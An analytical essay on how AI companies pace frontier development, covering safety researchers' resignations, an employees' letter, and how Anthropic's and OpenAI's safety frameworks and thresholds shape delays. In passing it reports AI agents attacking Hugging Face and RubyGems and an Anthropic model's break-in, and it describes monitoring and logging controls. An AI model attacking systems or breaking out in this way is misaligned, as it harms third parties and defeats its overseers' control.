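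He did want a different speed. In a TIME interview, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he called for leading companies to agree, at a minimum, not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. Amodei asked for similar joint restraint that same week. Anthropic later took a very small step in the same direction on its own, with a 14-day wait.

Coxon said that many colleagues shared his fears before he left, but kept working out of a kind of fatalism. They had accepted that the race would happen anyway and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. He also said that what could feel like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify carrying on. These are one man's impressions, but Hubinger's reply supports at least the claim that fear was common.

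Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. He thought that merely holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. He said a joint slowdown faced two obstacles, a lack of political will and the risk that companies which agreed to restrain themselves would break antitrust law.

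Benton agreed with his colleagues about the danger, and he vouched for the sincerity of the estimate given by Hubinger, his former manager. But he doubted that the public would support limits on a technology it couldn't observe, so he decided to join METR and assess companies from outside. Two disclosures that week illustrated his point about secrecy. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reported that researchers had disclosed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software repository RubyGems four months after it happened. Anthropic had also disclosed a January break-in by one of its own models.

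People who see the same risk can make opposite choices about whether to stay at an AI company. Suppose two researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and care only about reducing it. One works on safety and thinks that staying lowers the risk by 0.002 percentage points through her research but raises it by 0.001 by helping her company race. The other works on pretraining and thinks that staying lowers the risk by 0.001 points and raises it by 0.002. The first should stay and the second should leave. Their shared estimate of 10 percent doesn't affect either choice, which depends only on how much each thinks she can change the risk. If both believe that the company would immediately replace them with someone equally good, both effects shrink to almost nothing, and staying becomes easier to justify however large the risk is.

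This fits Coxon and Hubinger, who did different jobs. Benton did the same kind of work as Hubinger and still left, so he must have had a different view of what he could achieve from inside the company.

Money doesn't seem to explain Coxon's departure. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that Coxon promised in November to give his equity away.

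### The employees' letter on pacing

In July, a much larger group of employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* without leaving their jobs. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and wrote that industry and governments "may need the option to buy time". Some reports overstated this request. The headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) implies that the signatories wanted development to slow down at once, while Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly described a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

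The open letter gained signatures quickly at first, then more slowly. It had 1,134 on its first day, 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August.

The organisers published a total but no count for each company. Of the 20 names at the top of their list, eight were from Anthropic, four from Google, four from OpenAI or its foundation, three from Meta and one from Thinking Machines, a smaller company. These were mostly senior people whom the organisers presumably chose to display, so the proportions are weak evidence about the other signatories.

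Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Employees of either company could therefore sign without opposing their employer, and might even have felt some pressure to do so.

Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote in a comment on the letter that AI would lead to "unprecedented social and safety risks". Two other senior Meta employees were also among the first 20 signers. Less than two months later, Zuckerberg said that the industry did not need to slow down together. The signatures are further evidence that Meta's other leaders sound more worried than he does. But signing did not commit them to disagreeing with him, since a person can want the tools for a slowdown without wanting one yet.

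Signatories also had different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wanted the world to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In RAND's model, incentives stop favouring speed only if such common knowledge exists. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote more cautiously that if AI turned out to be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about introducing it.

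The signatures are not a survey of staff opinion. A survey asks everyone in a defined group, or a random sample of it, and records disagreement as well as agreement. The letter had no way to record disagreement. Its total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. If 5,000 employees were eligible, 1,324 signatures would be about 26 percent of them, and if 50,000 were eligible, less than 3 percent. Either way, the total would not show what the rest thought. Some may have considered the request too weak, disliked public letters, or never seen this one.

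An anonymous survey at each developer would be far more useful. It could ask employees how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether their company should slow down even if its rivals don't. Answers to the second question would show whether staff want something different from what their leaders already offer.

The letter's premise that no company can slow down alone was also too strong, since Anthropic later postponed pretraining without any agreement in place, although a short delay is much easier than a long one.

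### What divided the two sides

The cases look different from one another once one asks the same questions of each:

| Dispute | Did the sides state different views of the danger? | Did they want different speeds? | Was a decision about pace at stake? | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–21 | No clear difference | Unclear | None that anyone has identified | Trust, and how to build safely |
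| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | No clear difference | Little evidence | Only indirectly, through safety approvals | Trust, and control of the company |
| Superalignment, 2024 | No, at least in public | Partly | Indirectly, through computing power | Resources and priorities |
| Coxon, 2026 | No, Hubinger agreed with him | Yes, by agreement among companies | No single decision | Whether any company in a race can act responsibly |
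| Benton, 2026 | No | Yes, by joint limits | No single decision | Whether he could do more from outside |

No dispute clearly meets all three conditions. The 2026 resignations come closest because Coxon and Benton openly objected to the pace, but people who agreed with them about the danger kept working at Anthropic. Of the five beliefs that separate views on speed, the disputants mostly shared the one about how likely a catastrophe is. They disagreed about whether good work inside one company can prevent a catastrophe and about who should slow development.

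People who describe the risk similarly in public may privately disagree about its size. Altman and Leike could both call AI dangerous while one put the risk at 2 percent and the other at 30, and a gap that large would probably lead to a dispute over computing power. Few of the people involved gave a number at the time, so the evidence can't rule this out.

Public disputes are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers who leave because their company is too cautious have little reason to warn the public, so the record contains hardly any such departures. Most arguments about speed are probably settled in private meetings, where someone asks for two more weeks of testing and a manager agrees or refuses. Minutes from the groups that approve releases, such as the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, would show whether the people who asked for more time were also those who most feared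 catastrophe.

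## Are written commitments a better guide than statements of concern?

AI companies' written safety rules have been a better guide to what they do than their general warnings about catastrophe. The rules have predicted fairly well which safeguards a company adds to a dangerous model, but less well whether the company slows down, partly because companies keep changing the rules.

### What psychologists know about attitudes and acts

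In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to these businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. He reported in *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) that 128 replied, and more than 90 percent of them said no.

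The person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk who greeted the couple, and its question was about Chinese people in general, not two polite guests travelling with a white American. In a 1977 review of the research, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein concluded more generally that an attitude predicts an act best when both are equally specific about the action, its target, the context and the time.

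Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed in 1979 how much this matters. They asked women about their attitudes and then found out who used the contraceptive pill over the next two years:

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

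Squaring the correlations shows that the most general attitude accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in behaviour, and the most specific for about 33 percent.

Stephen Kraus found a similar pattern when he combined 88 studies in 1995. The average correlation between attitudes and later behaviour was 0.38. In eight studies that directly compared matching and non-matching measures, the correlation was 0.54 when the attitude was as specific as the behaviour and 0.13 when it was not.

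A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show that changing someone's intentions changes what they do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran addressed this in 2006 by combining 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so roughly half of the change carried over. Plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" help people act on their intentions. In 94 tests that Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined the same year, such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations.

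The statement "AI could end humanity" is as general as the question about birth control. It doesn't specify an action, a model or a date, so someone who believes it could train the next model sooner, later or not at all. The commitment "When a model can do X, we will do Y before releasing it" specifies an action and the model it applies to. It gives no date, but a forecaster can watch for X. Based on the psychological evidence, the commitment should predict a developer's behavior much better.

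These findings apply only partly to companies. In the studies, the same person held the attitude and performed the act, but in a company the chief executive may give the interview while a policy team writes the rule and a product manager sets the release date. Most participants also had little to gain from their answers, whereas a company may benefit from how customers, regulators and investors read its safety framework. But a company can pay people to enforce its rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a designated officer oversees the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

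Companies can also adopt rules that have little effect on their work, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called decoupling in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt the policies outsiders expect because appearing responsible brings money and support. If a policy would get in the way of daily work, they argued, the organisation keeps the policy without changing the work and avoids close inspection. James Westphal and Edward Zajac later found that many American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, which pleased investors, and then did not carry them out.

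Decoupling can happen even if the people who wrote the policy were sincere. It is easiest when outsiders cannot check what the organisation does, which is usually the case in AI.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models before release and protect unreleased model weights. Sixteen companies had signed by the following summer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, with an average a little over 50 percent.

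The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. A zero means that a company published no evidence of protecting its weights, not that it left them unprotected, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. The zeros could therefore reflect either decoupling or ordinary secrecy.

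The government is partly to blame, because it created no way to monitor the commitments and much of the wording was vague. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends publicly verifiable commitments tailored to specific companies. Even perfect scores would reveal little about pace, because none of the eight commitments limits how fast a company may build. OpenAI had the highest score and has also set the most capability records.

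The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are more relevant. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, or 60 percent of the signatories. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among those without one. xAI had published a draft and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without any safety information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

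The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to keep and to check than the promise to stop. An outsider can hardly ever show that a company has broken the promise to stop, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own models against them.

### Anthropic's changing rules

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before most of its rivals had anything similar. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models.

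This was close to an ideal commitment for a forecaster, because it connected a condition to a decision about pace and didn't depend on rivals. But Anthropic had produced nine versions of the policy by July 2026, an average of one revision about every four months. These changes matter most here:

| Date | Change | What happened around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Made the required safeguards and tests less prescriptive | |
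| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for each level before reaching the one below it | Two months before Anthropic applied ASL-3 |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from those whom ASL-3 security had to stop | Eight days before the release of Opus 4, the first ASL-3 model |
| 24 February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause | |
| 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research | A week before the date that the next risk report covered |

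In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 in May 2025, it had described the capabilities that would require ASL-4 but had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic had a case for the change, since dangerous abilities don't arrive in distinct steps. But a forecaster who relied on the 2023 policy would have been misled.

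The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic explained that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. This is plausible, but a company that could not meet its own standard in time for a launch might write the same thing, and the timing fits both explanations.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommended the most demanding safeguards to the industry but no longer promised to adopt them alone. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors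 are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This is the familiar argument for conditional restraint, and Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had strong rivals. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It never announced a pause under the old promise, and withdrew it before circumstances had tested it. This is less useful to a forecaster than a promise broken under pressure, because it doesn't show how much pressure the company would have resisted.

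In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. They had contrasted it with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push capabilities forward, and had said he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many of them now expected the company to make some effort, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.

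*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The company also announced and explained the change. Version 3 may be a better guide than version 1, even though it demands less, because a modest promise that a company keeps is more useful for prediction than a strict one that it will drop. Anthropic's later decision to postpone pretraining also counts somewhat against the critics' forecast.

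However, Version 3 largely replaced lists of required controls for future models with a less specific requirement that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models are safe. Anthropic found the lists too rigid, and an argument can cover dangers that nobody foresaw. But outsiders can check whether a control exists much more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong, and competent people may disagree about that.

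California law now makes it somewhat harder for AI developers to ignore their published rules. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law does not discourage companies from rewriting their rules. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

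### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A rule has no effect until someone decides that its condition has been met, and at present the company usually decides. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much discretion this gives a company.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, if automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the speedup, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Progress at twice that rate would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

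The result depends heavily on what counts as normal. If b is the normal yearly gain and g the actual one, progress is running at

ln g / ln b

times the normal rate. With a gain of 81 and a normal gain of 9, this is exactly 2. If the normal gain were 12, it would be about 1.8, and the company would still be below the threshold after exactly the same year of research.

The July 2026 revision settled a different ambiguity. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall rate constant. It reasoned that the rule was meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that steady progress need not lead to it. The reasoning is sound, but the revision made the threshold harder to cross a week before the date of the company's next assessment against it.

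Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that its models had not crossed the threshold. In its November review, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the case was so close because, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private version of the report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

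No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's separate estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had a margin of error many times wider than that gap. Anthropic may therefore have applied its rule honestly and still reached the wrong answer. When the evidence is this close, the outcome depends heavily on who decides, and a company that wants to keep building will obviously prefer the answer that lets it.

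Outside reviewers can limit this freedom. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That conclusion may still have been true, and METR later agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But without outside review, the public would have had only Anthropic's word. Anthropic can still redact what the reviewers publish, as it did with METR's assessment of acceleration.

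Anthropic changed its position on the threshold within days that autumn. On 2 November it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR published its review three days later. According to thezvi, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed the threshold. On 9 November the company wrote that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met it, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

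The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because one was about a single model and the other was about what Anthropic expected from future models and from its overall rate of progress. The rule sensibly allows this, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it, so a company that waits for them will add its safeguards too late. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so nobody outside the company could check the forecast.

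The determination shows that Anthropic was willing to apply its own rule in a legal document, shortly before asking the public to buy its shares. The determination is weaker evidence of restraint, because crossing the threshold under version 3 doesn't by itself require a pause. The company has to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment systematically, and report on this work to an outside reviewer.

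### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay models in some circumstances, but those circumstances depend on its competitors. An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios and uses "highly capable" to mean a model that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Scenario | Anthropic's promise | Did it apply in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Probably not, since its rivals were only a few months behind |
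| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their precautions | Probably not, after OpenAI's repeated security failures |
| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | Possibly, but it would not require a delay |

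The promises to delay apply only when Anthropic is far ahead or when everyone is careful. Neither applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when most people would worry about speed. Anthropic would reply that a delay achieves least in such a race. That is consistent with its reasons for version 3, but it means the rule is least useful for forecasting Anthropic's speed when a forecast is most needed.

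Anthropic must still meet some conditions before it continues in such a race. If it decides that the risk from systems like its own is high but its contribution is small, it must publish a report explaining the comparison with its rivals and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body. These steps might not slow the company, but they would give outsiders some warning of what it was doing.

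A forecaster relying on these promises would not have expected Anthropic to postpone pretraining in November, but it did. Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, fifteen days before it declared the threshold met, so the declaration did not formally trigger the delay. The policy was a better guide to how the company used the delay. Mathur reported that Anthropic built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The policy requires much the same kind of work at the threshold.

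The policy also allows restraint that it doesn't require. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer, so the November delay was consistent with the policy, but no delay would have been equally consistent. By early November, Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over AI development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

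OpenAI has a similar escape clause. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed and to announce any adjustment. Those are real constraints, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a company's rule is 80 percent likely to survive until a dangerous model arrives. If it survives, the forecaster thinks the company is 80 percent likely to agree that it applies, and if the company agrees, the condition about rivals is 80 percent likely to be met. Although each step is likely, the chance that the rule will require a delay is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

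### OpenAI's Critical level

Forecasters have made some correct predictions using OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated the risk from each model after OpenAI had applied its safeguards. The company could release only models that scored "medium" or lower and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower, so it would have to stop developing a model that remained "critical".

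The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reduced the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A group of internal safety leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership.

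OpenAI applied its High threshold much as written. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out long tasks on a computer, with the safeguards for High biological risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to act as if it might. Transformer reported that OpenAI checked every request about biology more closely before the system answered. A forecaster who had read the framework in April could have predicted these precautions from it, but not from Altman's remarks about extinction.

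The evidence from the Critical threshold is more mixed. Sixteen months before OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, the framework stated that a model with such hacking ability would lead to restrictions during development, not just at release. It also identified the danger that would cause the restrictions more precisely than any public statement by OpenAI's leaders.

It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything the framework required. Read strictly, the text required a complete halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI stopped only part of the work. OpenAI could reasonably answer that Astra had not definitely reached the threshold, or that the company's new security rules were those safeguards. But the framework let the leaders who wanted to release the model decide how to interpret it, so a reader could have used it to predict some restriction, but not how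 much.

The framework can explain only part of OpenAI's wider pause in August, because the company might have paused after the attack on Hugging Face even without written rules.

Other thresholds have had no visible effect on pace. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that when Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it reported that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google's rules called for more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards at that point, not for holding the model back, so the release broke no rule. A forecaster therefore needs to know what a company promised to do at a threshold as well as where the threshold is.

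thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no longer takes such documents literally. He expects a company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the model is obviously dangerous. ChatGPT Agent and Astra fit the second half of this, since OpenAI imposed safeguards before it was sure that either model required them. The first half is harder to test, because a company that quietly decides a crossing doesn't count may never disclose it. If he is right, the wording of a rule matters less than what the people applying it believe about the danger, and their private estimates would be worth more to a forecaster than either the rule or their public warnings.

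Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. It was also adding stronger monitoring, so the new rules may well be stricter in some respects. But if the new rules let a Critical model continue under close monitoring where the old text required a halt, anyone who relied on the old text will have overestimated how long OpenAI would stop.

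## What can be inferred about motives from statements and decisions?

The private beliefs of the people who apply a safety rule may matter more than its wording, as thezvi suspects. If so, a forecaster needs to know what those people believe and want, which outsiders have to infer from what leaders say and what their companies do. A warning about extinction is weak evidence of a leader's motives, and a delay is stronger evidence only if the company had no other good reason to wait.

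### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Listeners can still learn something from it, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a choice that affects them both. The sender reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

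Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only its developer knows the value. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the developer wants them 0.1 lighter. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would understate it. But the developer can credibly call the danger "low" or "high". If it switches from one word to the other at x, the regulator takes "low" to mean x/2 on average and "high" to mean (1 + x)/2. A developer whose model is exactly at x wants rules of strictness x − 0.1, and it is indifferent between the two words only if that lies halfway between them:

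x − 0.1 = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = 0.7.

The developer therefore says "high" only when the danger is above 0.7, and the regulator takes the word to mean 0.85 on average. If the developer instead wants rules 0.1 stricter than the regulator does, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals, it says "high" whenever the danger is above 0.3, and the regulator takes the word to mean only 0.65 on average. The same warning is thus stronger evidence of danger when it comes from a company that would rather avoid regulation. If the rules the two sides want differ by 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from either word.

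According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, a sender can reveal everything to a receiver who shares their interests, but nothing to one whose interests are exactly opposed.

Some kinds of statement deserve more trust than others. Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes a range from cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, to verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but cannot lie. Teaching material from Duke University (2025) suggests that the reports American companies file on major events are close to verifiable disclosure. Managers' earnings forecasts are further from it, because forecasts have some legal protection. By the same reasoning, "we have postponed training" in a prospectus deserves more trust than "we expect to slow down" in an interview.

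### Costly signals

Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains how an act can be more convincing than a claim. Employers in his model can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones, but they can see how much education each has. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education level y costs an unproductive worker y and a productive one y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education level is at least y* and 1 to everyone else.

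An unproductive worker won't get the education if 2 − y* < 1, which means y* > 1. A productive worker will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. Any requirement y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if they learn nothing from the education.

A delay can separate worried developers from the rest because worried developers count the reduced danger as a benefit, so they lose less by waiting. But waiting is also easy for a rich company, or for one whose model isn't finished, so a delay may be a sign of wealth or an unfinished product rather than concern.

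Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. They use four mechanisms that the political scientist Kai Quek set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The first two columns of the table follow their definitions, and the third applies them to decisions from 2023 to 2026:

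| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Possible case among developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the cost | Six weeks of lost pretraining |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | OpenAI's extra monitoring |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost later | Secure computing clusters, which also protect trade secrets |

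Quek found in experiments that all four types of cost could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

*Decoding Intentions* contrasts OpenAI's release of a system card alongside GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude until a rival had released something similar. The paper counts the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and treats the delay as a credible sign that the company wanted to avoid frantic corner-cutting. Toner, who co-wrote the paper, has said this comparison led Altman to try to get her off OpenAI's board. The argument is sound only if Anthropic expected to lose a lot of money by waiting, which outsiders can't know.

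Even a costly signal can become less reliable as the sender grows more powerful. Patell and Guest (2026) raise this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. The problem affects companies as well. Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion in reputation by breaking a promise. It will keep the promise while breaking it would earn $100 million, but perhaps not once breaking it would earn $10 billion. An aggressive developer could make the same promise and wait until breaking it became profitable. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic's promise to pause was in force when investors valued the company at $183 billion and had gone by the time they valued it at $380 billion. That timing fits the idea that growing power weakened the promise,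 though Anthropic gave other reasons.

The sender's aims may also change, because new people take over or the same people change their minds. Most of the directors who oversaw OpenAI in early 2023 had left a year later, so signals of their intentions were a poor guide to the new board's.

Delaying hurts a developer's business even when its leaders sincerely worry about catastrophic risk, so the absence of a delay doesn't show that they were lying about their views.

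### The audiences for a warning

A chief executive who warns about catastrophe in public can't choose who hears it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal's meaning depends on the information it shares and the behaviour it encourages, so the same warning can do several jobs at once:

| Audience | What it may reward | What it may punish |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Candour, and a workable proposal | Demands that mainly help the speaker |
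| Investors | Evidence that the technology is powerful | The prospect of delays and lawsuits |
| Recruits | A reputation for taking danger seriously | Work that seems reckless, or too slow |
| Staff | Leaders who share their fears | Words that the company's conduct contradicts |
| Courts | Disclosure of a known risk | Proof that the company knew of a danger and carried on |

Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of such a reputation, and then showed how staff can punish a company by resigning after four months.

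A warning about catastrophic risk often has conflicting effects on the company that issues it. It may attract a safety researcher but frighten a customer, and a lawyer might later read it to a jury. To judge whether a warning served the company's interests, outsiders therefore have to ask whether the company gained overall, not just whether one audience liked it.

### Are the warnings marketing?

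One cynical explanation is that leaders warn about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. TechRadar quotes Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Surfshark, who thinks such warnings can amount to a "marketing move" that distracts people from scams and other harms AI already causes. Surfshark sells protection against online crime, so his warning about scams helps his employer too. Neither his warning nor Amodei's is false just because it might help a company sell its products.

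If talk of extinction sold AI, the people with the most AI to sell should talk about it most. But most heads of the largest technology companies have played the danger down or avoided the subject:

| Executive | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about general intelligence arriving (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
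| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" (2018) |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven (2023) |
| Tim Cook | Apple | Called for regulation but did not answer a question about extinction (2023) |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Named loss of human control as a possible downside (2023) |

Pichai is a partial exception, and Musk is a complete one. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed the extinction statement, although his chief executive did not. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, while Huang was dismissing the danger, so a company could profit from AI without frightening anyone.

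Zuckerberg seems to have thought warnings about AI were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to meet in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

These statements are good evidence against the claim that the largest technology companies invented the danger to sell products. They are weaker evidence against the same claim about OpenAI and Anthropic. A start-up has to persuade investors that its technology will change the world, and warning of its dangers could help. The same warning could hurt Microsoft or Apple, which already had customers, profits and regulators to worry about.

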